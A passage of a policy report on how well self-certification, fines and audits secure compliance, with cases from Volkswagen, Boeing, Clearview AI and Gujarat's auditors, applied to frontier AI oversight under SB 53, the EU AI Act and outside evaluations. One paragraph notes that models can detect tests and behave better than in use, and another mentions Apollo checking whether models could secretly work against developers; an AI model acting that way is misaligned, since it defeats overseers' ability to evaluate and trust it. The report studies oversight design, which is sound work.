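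Companies still certify themselves under the current scheme. The reforms dealt with the faults Galexia could see from outside, such as lapsed members and missing complaint procedures. Whether companies now treat the data differently is unknown. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2008 review, and a repeat would not answer that question.

### CE marking

The closest legal parallel to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules is CE marking for ordinary products, which many manufacturers also certify themselves. National market surveillance authorities later check a small share of the products on sale. They can fine manufacturers or importers, with penalties that vary by country, but they usually respond to a dangerous product by ordering it off the market.

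When the European Commission proposed stronger checks on products in 2017, it reported that 32% of the toys authorities had inspected broke the rules on safety or consumer information. The figure was 40% for protective equipment, 47% for construction products and 58% for electronics. Authorities mostly inspect products they already suspect, so these rates are a poor guide to the average product. They also include missing labels as well as real hazards. In 2020 European consumer groups bought 250 products from online marketplaces and found that 66% failed safety tests, but they too had chosen types of product likely to be unsafe.

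Telle's Norwegian experiment is more informative because officials visited importers at random. They found violations at just over half, though not every violation would have made a product dangerous. The trend in compliance is unknown because authorities check different products each year, so a rise in the failure rate can mean that products have become worse or that inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to check.

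Most kettles sold in Europe are nevertheless safe. Large brands risk losing customers, retailers don't want to sell products that catch fire, and an injured buyer can sue. Manufacturers also have a detailed technical standard to follow, which specifies, for instance, how hot the handle may get. Providers of high-risk AI systems may have no such standard.

### Volkswagen

In the US, carmakers run most of the emissions tests on their own new models and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of them before approving a model. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the pattern of an official test. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

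Volkswagen risked a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars regulators first identified. It broke the law anyway, presumably because the people involved thought the chance of detection was close to zero, and it went undetected for about six years.

Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two were Volkswagens, and both emitted far more pollution than they had in the laboratory. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 diesel models.

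### Boeing

Boeing's case involved delegation, which is slightly different from self-certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually delegated most of the certification plans to these Boeing employees.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to act weakly and in rare conditions, but later made it much more powerful and let it act on data from a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not learn how much the system had changed, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

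In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But their deception doesn't explain the whole failure. A congressional investigation obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees in which 39% said they had felt undue pressure. Other engineers misjudged how quickly pilots would react to a fault, an honest mistake that a larger fine for lying would not have prevented but an independent reviewer might have caught.

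Both companies eventually paid total costs in the tens of billions of dollars, so the threat of losses from being exposed was not enough on its own to prevent either failure. The two cases are unrepresentative, though, because people remember them for how badly they went. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became far safer, and most aircraft certified this way have had no comparable defect.

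### What separates high compliance from low?

Much of the variation within each field comes from how difficult or damaging it was to comply. Experienced sponsors reported more trials on time, more hospitals published the harmless price display than the revealing data file, and Safe Harbor members found it easier to sign a declaration than to arrange a complaints procedure. In several of these cases, the main deterrent was what the information would reveal, rather than the work of preparing it. The same was true of the training-data summaries that large AI developers held back in Europe.

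Clearer rules can also improve compliance, at least up to a point. After the Final Rule clarified the requirements for reporting clinical trials, reporting improved without any fines, but the share of trials reported on time then levelled off at about 40%. The rule helped sponsors who had been confused, but it gave no new incentive to those who were late for other reasons.

Visibility has less effect than one might expect, and exposure seems to change a firm's conduct mainly when it reaches someone with power over the firm. When clinical trial results are overdue, a public website shows the sponsor's name and the number of days overdue, yet most sponsors are late. Few of the people who notice can punish them. Patients don't choose a medicine by its maker's reporting record, and the FDA, which could impose a fine, prefers not to. Volkswagen's violation was almost invisible, but once it was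 discovered, regulators could withhold approvals.

Outsiders' ability to count violations clearly affects the measured compliance rate, but its effect on conduct is less clear. Researchers could calculate the 40.9% rate for trials because the registry lists every trial, including those without results. Safe Harbor had a list of members, but outsiders couldn't see how those members treated data. New York's hiring law has no list of covered employers. A field with a low published compliance rate may therefore just have better records than a field with no published violations.

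### How well do these cases fit AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are few, rich and closely watched, which should make them more likely to comply with visible duties. They are much more like the largest drug companies than the small university teams that lower the average compliance rate for clinical trials. Using the trial figures to forecast that 40% of frontier developers will publish their safety frameworks on time would therefore be far too pessimistic. Every well-known developer that clearly has to publish a framework under SB 53 seems to have one.

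The comparison with trials is also too generous because standards for AI safety are less settled than those for trial reporting were, even before the Final Rule. Whether a sponsor has posted results is a question of fact, and the deadline has been reasonably clear since 2017. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, was about what OpenAI's own framework meant. Regulators can't settle AI safety standards just by drafting more carefully, because experts don't yet agree on how to measure the risks.

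Volkswagen and Boeing are better comparisons than the trial registry for a developer's most important conduct, such as how it tests a model or uses it internally, because the state sees only the evidence the company sends it. An AI developer may be harder to check than Volkswagen was. The engineers in West Virginia could test an ordinary car on the road, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so a model could behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did, without anyone at the company intending it.

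Volkswagen and Boeing also needed regulators' approval to sell each new model, and the FAA could ground the 737 MAX, as it did after the second crash. California lacks these powers over frontier AI developers, which can release a model without approval under SB 53 if they publish the required documents. The European Commission's position is closer to the FAA's because it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. However, it can do so only after the model's release, and it has not yet used that power.

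## What happens when fines are imposed but not paid?

A fine deters a company only if it expects to pay. Earlier sections used examples in which the state collects half or nine-tenths of the penalties it imposes, but real collection rates can be far lower. Between 2015 and 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered illegal callers to pay $208.4 million, and the government collected $6,790. Ireland's data protection regulator has collected less than half a percent of its fines since 2020. Despite this similar record, Ireland will probably collect much of its money eventually.

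A fine may go unpaid because the company appeals, which often suspends payment, because it keeps its money and property where the regulator can't seize them, or because the authorities don't pursue the debt. Each of these affects the expected penalty differently.

An appeal delays the penalty and makes it less certain, but doesn't usually remove it. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of losing its appeal against a €100 million fine. If it loses, it will pay in five years without interest, and in the meantime it can earn 8% a year on the money. The expected cost of the fine is then about €48 million in today's money, plus lawyers' fees. That is still a substantial deterrent, and the company has reason to change its conduct during the appeal because the regulator could fine it again.

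If a country has no way to collect a fine from a company, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine, and a second fine for ignoring the first adds nothing. The company then has reason to obey only if it wants something else from the country, such as customers.

When the authorities don't try to collect an unpaid fine, the expected penalty is low but could rise at any time, because the state can decide to hire more staff or sue. If companies that have never been fined see others ignore fines without consequences, they will also think they are less likely to have to pay one.

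### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces and government agencies. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. Several European regulators have found that this violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or its British version.

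| Regulator | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2020 | €10,000 |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Hamburg fined Clearview a small amount for withholding information from an investigation, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*. The other fines mostly concern the database itself. Excluding Hamburg's and the UK's, the fines total €95.7 million, and the Dutch regulator can add up to €5.1 million if Clearview disobeys its order to stop.

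Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing and had apparently not deleted Europeans' data. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, an article on a Czech technology site, cites reports from November 2025 that also found no sign of payment. France's second fine shows the problem with penalising a company that is out of reach. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* explains that the French regulator imposed it because Clearview had disobeyed the order that came with the first fine. Clearview seems to have ignored the second fine too.

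Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it. When the Dutch fine was announced, its chief legal officer said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU, and did nothing there that would bring it under the GDPR (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). But the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and regulators say Clearview does this by keeping a searchable database of people's faces and online traces.

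Only British courts have examined Clearview's argument about jurisdiction in depth, because the company appealed against the UK fine but did not challenge the EU decisions. In 2023 a lower tribunal decided that the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. According to the summary in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), monitoring can be fully automated, and the law also covers a company whose data processing relates to its clients' monitoring. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified.

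That has not happened yet, because Clearview got permission to appeal again. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and no judgment was known by early December. In Canada, Clearview lost a similar argument in February, when British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a decision against it. *Beyond BC* (Feltrin, 2026) notes that the province's privacy law can apply even to a company that has stopped doing business there.

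These rulings settle whose law applies, but not who can collect the fine. Even if the Information Commissioner wins every remaining stage of the case, it will still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York.

### Attempts to reach the company and its executives

European regulators have had trouble even delivering their decisions to Clearview AI. Greece sent its notice through its consulate in New York, but no Clearview representative turned up to receive it, according to an internal document from September 2024. Italy tried through its own consulate and got no reply. An Italian commissioner, Guido Scorza, then asked the US FTC for help notifying the company. He hoped an American judge could afterwards order Clearview to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

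According to a 2021 study for the EU's data protection board, cited by Solomon, many countries, including the US, don't treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. No treaty between the US and EU countries provides for enforcing them. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

The Dutch regulator has tried indirect pressure. It warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and said it would investigate whether the company's directors were personally liable. NL Times quotes its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that directors are liable if they know of a violation, can stop it and don't.

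The latest attempt relies on criminal law. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Some privacy violations are crimes in Austria, punishable by up to one year in prison, which managers would have to serve themselves. Prosecutors can also use EU-wide procedures that privacy regulators lack. But an executive who never visits Europe would face little risk, and no charges were known by early December 2026.

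### Why has Ireland collected so little?

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission handles many of the largest GDPR cases. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) gives the amounts the commission had collected by January 2026.

| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected |
|---|---|---|
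| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | Over €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026, the fines imposed totalled about €4.5 billion, but the amount paid was still barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

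The fines remain unpaid mainly because an Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. Companies had appealed in most of the cases, and the regulator said in January that many of these cases depended on a dispute over WhatsApp before the EU's highest court. It considered none of the fines uncollectable. The regulator is judging its own ability to collect, but its view is believable because companies like Google and Meta have large businesses in Ireland and could easily pay.

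The 0.4% collected so far is a bad estimate of the chance that a company will pay, because if the courts eventually confirm 70% of the fines by value, the state could collect about 70%. The delay is still serious. Four years or more after the 2021 fines, the regulator had collected less than 0.5% of them.

Some companies change their conduct long before they pay. In September 2026 Ireland fined Google €403 million over its use of location data between 2018 and early 2020. By then Google had already given users more control, such as the option to have some data deleted automatically (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). Uber had also changed its practices before the Dutch regulator fined it €825 million in August 2026 for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts without real human involvement (Hunton, *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over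 Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, 2026). Uber has appealed the fine.

The investigations may have prompted these changes, but so may bad publicity or ordinary product decisions. The early changes also didn't help people who had already been affected. The European consumer organisation BEUC, one of the groups behind the Google complaints, argues that late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement.

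### Robocalls and mines

Robocalls are automated phone calls, and many of them break US telemarketing law. The FCC fined robocallers $208 million but collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000, according to government records that The Wall Street Journal obtained (reprinted in Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million*). An FCC spokesman said the agency can't enforce its own penalties and passes unpaid ones to the Justice Department (Harton, 2019). He added that many of the violators were individuals and small operations. Some of the fines were therefore probably uncollectable because the violators didn't have the money.

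The FTC, which pursues similar callers, had done better, collecting $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it since 2004 (IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties*).

The FCC later imposed larger fines, including one of $225 million, then a record, against Texas telemarketers in 2021 for about a billion calls selling health insurance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Imposes Record $225 Million Fine for Spoofed Health Insurance Robocalls*, 2021). At the earlier collection rate, the government would get about $7,300 of that. A caller who knew the rate would have no financial reason to stop. The collection figures don't show what callers did, though, and a small operation that ignores its fine may close down, carry on or start again under another name.

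Mine safety offers more direct evidence of how companies behave when fines go unpaid. In 2014, NPR and the trade newsletter Mine Safety and Health News compared federal records of unpaid safety penalties with injury records. They found that about 2,700 mine owners owed nearly $70 million in overdue penalties, and that injury rates were 50% higher at mines with overdue penalties than at mines that paid.

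Unpaid fines may have made some owners careless, but comparing mines that have overdue penalties with other mines can't show that they did. An owner who is short of money may skimp on repairs and also leave fines unpaid. A dangerous mine also receives more fines, so it has more chances to fall behind. Suppose that badly run mines injure six in every 100 workers a year and well-run mines three, whether or not they pay their fines. If 80% of the mines with overdue penalties are badly run, compared with 20% of the rest, and all mines are the same size, the average injury rates are 5.4 and 3.6. The mines with overdue penalties would then have a 50% higher injury rate, even though collecting every fine would prevent no injuries.

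Better evidence would come from following the same mines before and after they stopped paying fines, or from a collection drive that reached some mines earlier than others. Inspectors can still use the 2014 comparison, because an overdue fine is a warning sign whatever the cause.

### Can an unpaid fine still hurt?

A company that never pays its fines may still lose customers, spend heavily on lawyers or have to stay out of a market. The Clearview case provides limited support for each of these effects.

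The evidence for exclusion from a market is the most convincing. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that its service seemed reachable from there only through software that disguises a user's location. European police forces that might have bought it now know that their own regulators consider it illegal. But Clearview had never fully launched in Europe, so it is hard to say how much business it lost. Staying out of the market also didn't stop Clearview from collecting Europeans' faces, which is what the regulators objected to.

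A company that doesn't pay its fine can still face legal costs. Clearview has been fighting the UK's decision for more than four years. One reason may be the order to delete British residents' data, which Clearview says could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Clearview's former chief executive has said that the company can't pick out French people's data to delete, because a photo doesn't reveal whether someone is a French citizen. If the same is true of British residents, obeying the order might mean deleting far more than their pictures. A company with that much at stake would fight the order even if it expected never to pay the fine.

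There is little sign that the fines damaged Clearview's reputation with its customers. Its database grew from over 10 billion images to over 60 billion, and it has reportedly won $9 million in US government contracts. This fits the pattern in the pollution studies, since the people in the photographs are not the ones who pay for the searches.

Clearview has made concessions mainly in the US, where courts can enforce rulings against it. In 2024 it settled privacy lawsuits in Illinois in a deal that lawyers estimated could be worth more than $50 million. It also accepted restrictions on its sales to private companies in a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Lupa.cz. Illinois lets individuals sue over the misuse of their biometric data, so these cases didn't depend on a regulator.

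### Which AI developers could avoid paying?

Regulators can easily pursue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for payment because all four have offices and many customers in both California and Europe. The companies could easily afford any fine under the American state laws. They might well appeal against a large European fine, but appeals may protect them less than they do in Ireland. In competition cases, a company that challenges a European Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If the Commission does the same under the AI Act, a developer that loses its appeal will have little chance of avoiding payment.

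Poor collection is not the main weakness of California's SB 53. The three-duty example assumed that the state collects half of its penalties. If it collected all of them, the expected penalty for hiding an incident would double to $60,000, still far below the $500,000 cost of reporting it. The developer would make the same choices.

Foreign developers vary more in how much they stand to lose by not paying a fine. A Chinese company that sells cloud services or runs a popular app in Europe has revenue there that a regulator could seize, and could lose access to the market. A small laboratory that only posts its models online may have neither revenue nor a market there. PimEyes, a face-search service founded in Poland, later moved to the Seychelles and Belize, apparently to escape European and American jurisdiction. A company that needs large data centres and corporate customers would find such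 a move much harder.

Enforcement is also harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can order a provider to withdraw a model, but users keep the copies they already have. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to have a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact, but it exempts providers of many open-source models. The GDPR has a similar requirement, which Clearview ignored.

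Regulators could still put pressure on the companies that host these models or build products with them, as the Dutch regulator did when it warned Clearview's potential customers. This would work best against commercial users, who have businesses in Europe to protect, and worst against people running a downloaded model on their own computers. Some foreign developers may also cooperate without being forced to. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek all published training-data summaries in the months around the Commission's first requests for information, before it had fined anyone. All three want users abroad, whereas Clearview says it does not want users in Europe.

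## What raises compliance when a regulator cannot check everything?

Between 1988 and 1996, American regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, on a sample of 217 large pulp and paper mills for exceeding their limits on two common water pollutants. Yet *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one more fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

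### How one fine affects other firms

Most of the fall in violations after a fine came from mills that the regulator hadn't fined. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's monthly emissions reports with the fines, warnings and inspections in its state over the previous two years. The response shared by all mills cut violations by about 64%, and the fined mill's extra response raised the total only to 67%. The shared effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. Formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

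A mill's managers can't look up their chance of being fined, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their regulator is strict and fines 20% of violations, and a 90% chance that it is lax and fines 1%. They then expect a fine for about 3% of violations. If the regulator fines a neighbour for a single violation, they should conclude that it is probably strict and raise their estimate to 14%. If they instead see ten violations go unpunished, they should lower it to about 1.2%.

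This wasn't an experiment, and a state may fine a mill during a wider crackdown that would have reduced violations anyway, or after an unusually bad spell that was about to end. The second possibility is less worrying, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation, while unexplained runs of violations at a mill faded within about four months. The mills also measured their own emissions, so a fine might have led them to lie. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported less compliance after a fine when an inspector was present.

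The first fine under California's SB 53 would probably get every frontier developer's attention, but it would raise only the other companies' estimate of the chance of being fined. The maximum fine would still be $1 million. In the three-duty example, the developer expected to pay $30,000 for hiding an incident. If the developer became certain that the state would punish every violation it detected, the expected fine would rise to $150,000, still well below the $500,000 cost of reporting. The same change in certainty would raise the expected fine far more in Europe, where the maximum is many times larger.

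### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and most paid less than a proper audit cost to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

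Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of measurement;
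- a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change overall, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

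Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same auditors reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. So the improvement seems to have come from their incentives and not from a better class of auditor. A false report pays if:

value of keeping the client > chance of a repeat measurement × loss if it exposes the auditor

Under the old system, a plant could replace its auditor, and the chance that anyone would repeat the auditor's measurements was close to zero. Random assignment removed most of the auditor's incentive to misreport, because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor, and repeat visits raised the risk of being caught. One of these changes might have been enough by itself, but Duflo and colleagues can't tell because they introduced all four together. They do have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

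Gujarat also had two things that AI regulators often lack. Its pollution limits were numerical, so auditors could tell from a reading whether a plant had exceeded them. The regulator also penalised violations surprisingly often when it had evidence of them, so plants had reason to fear an honest audit.

### Getting the data from somebody else

A regulator may not need an auditor if another party already holds the information and has no reason to hide it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment conducted with the Danish tax authority on over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

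The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the authority. They found a good deal of evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Many Danes seem to report their wages honestly because they would be caught immediately if they didn't. The audits may have missed some undeclared income, such as wages paid in cash, so the real gap between the two kinds of income could be larger or smaller than measured.

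Taxpayers whom the authority had audited self-reported more income the following year. The letters also raised compliance, especially when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Official notices had no detectable effect at the American mills, possibly because a mill that received a notice but no fine after a violation learned mainly that violations don't lead to fines. From the tax letters, recipients learned something new about their chance of detection by an authority that plainly carries out audits.

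Third parties could report some facts about AI developers, as employers report wages to the tax authority. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing power a customer has bought, which would help a state identify frontier developers and so reduce null compliance. *Certified Safe* lists better tracking of computing power as one of its three urgent recommendations. Companies that AI agents have attacked also hold their own evidence, as Hugging Face did. But Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, and no outsider routinely receives records of how a developer tests a model or uses it internally, so a regulator has to rely on what developers report about these subjects, as the Danish tax authority does with the self-employed.

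### When do firms keep promises to police themselves?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities improved their compliance after committing to police their own conduct. The facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act, and the study covered 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to do so.

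They propose that managers who volunteer see the commitment as their own, while managers who promise under threat are trying to make the threat go away. Surveillance then keeps managers from forgetting the promise. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a short article on the research, reports Short's view that activists can add to this surveillance by providing "another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project did this for SB 53 when it compared OpenAI's framework with the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex.

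Regulators didn't threaten facilities at random, so the finding about threats needs some caution. A facility that volunteers when no one is threatening it may have meant to improve anyway. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence, and their finding is not a reason for regulators to stop threatening firms. For AI, their results suggest that a safety framework will change a developer's conduct more if somebody regularly checks it, and that a developer with a history of broken promises is a poor candidate for more self-regulation.

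### The honesty pledge that didn't work

Some governments and companies hoped for a much cheaper remedy, which was to have people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The best-known support for this idea was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, who reasoned that signing first reminds people of their moral standards before they have a chance to lie. Their evidence included a field study of car insurance customers, who had a financial reason to understate how far they drove. Those who signed at the top reported about 10% more driving.

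In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported six new studies, including a large direct replication of one of the original laboratory experiments, and found no effect. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Customers' supposed mileage was spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, as if it came from a random number generator rather than real drivers. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

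Signed declarations are common in AI regulation, including under the EU AI Act. A signature identifies who is responsible and may make a false statement easier to punish. But there is no good evidence that changing where people sign a form makes them more honest.

### What will Illinois's audits check?

According to National Law Review, Illinois's yearly audits will begin in 2028, with the full report going to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and a redacted summary going to the public. A developer therefore can't use redactions to hide a bad result from the authority that could penalise it.

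The financial arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. The developer must commission the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor. The ban on financial interests between the two should exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it can hardly exclude the audit fee. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year will have a reason to be lenient, as auditors did under Gujarat's old system.

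Illinois could correct much of this without changing what the audits cover. It could assign auditors itself, collect a fixed fee from each developer into a common pool, and have a second team repeat part of the work. New York already charges developers to fund its new AI office, so a common pool is plausible.

A harder problem is that the auditor will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, even a perfectly independent auditor can report little more than whether it applied any. Audits may even give developers another reason to make vague promises. Auditors could counter this by reporting when a promise is too unclear to check, provided the public summary includes such remarks.

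The penalty for skipping the audit is also small. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million. A developer that skipped it would risk a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so it would save money if the fine were the only consequence. It would probably comply anyway, because journalists and the state could easily notice a missing audit. It would be more tempted to buy a cheap audit, which would satisfy the law on paper.

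### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that, since GPT-4, independent groups have tested early versions of its models for abilities such as hacking and deception. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the company's staff follow its safety procedures. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outsiders see more of what happens inside the companies.

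Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

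The publication terms are fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR already had some practice with redacted material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version with five passages that the public couldn't see and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

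Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. It reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will be able to publish without approval. Negotiations over such rights have been difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story.

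OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Goodfire will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and so is partly a service to the company.

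The table compares the Illinois audit with the two voluntary arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | Illinois audit, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, which must commission the audit | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | METR has said in the past that it takes no fees from developers for evaluations | No terms reported |
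| What may the developer redact? | Parts of the public summary, but not the state's copy | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Who may publish? | The public gets a summary and the state gets the full report | METR, without approval | Apollo, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| Does a law require it? | Yes | No | No |

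Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, but that the access falls short of the "employee-level access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

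Critics focus on access to people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject each member of the assessors' teams.

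OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This response is reasonable for a programme that is a few weeks old. But the restrictions apply where they could do the most damage, because assessors can use documents to check a company's written claims but often need an employee to tell them which documents to request.

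Both programmes are voluntary, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluations in their non-binding agreement with the White House, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report could decline to renew the arrangement, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access will know this.

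### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal violations that inspectors and auditors would miss, because they are present when the violations happen. But SB 53 limits its special whistleblower protection to staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards. The special protection may not cover contractors, or an engineer who builds training software and happens to learn of a hidden incident.

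Suppose 20 people at a company know about a hidden incident, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it if the law protects them and no chance otherwise. If the law protects all 20, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If it protects only three, the chance is about 9%. The developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $5 million if the public found out, would report the incident if it thought the chance of detection was above about 10%. Protecting only three people could therefore lead it to hide the incident. Colleagues influence one another, so the true chances could differ a good deal.

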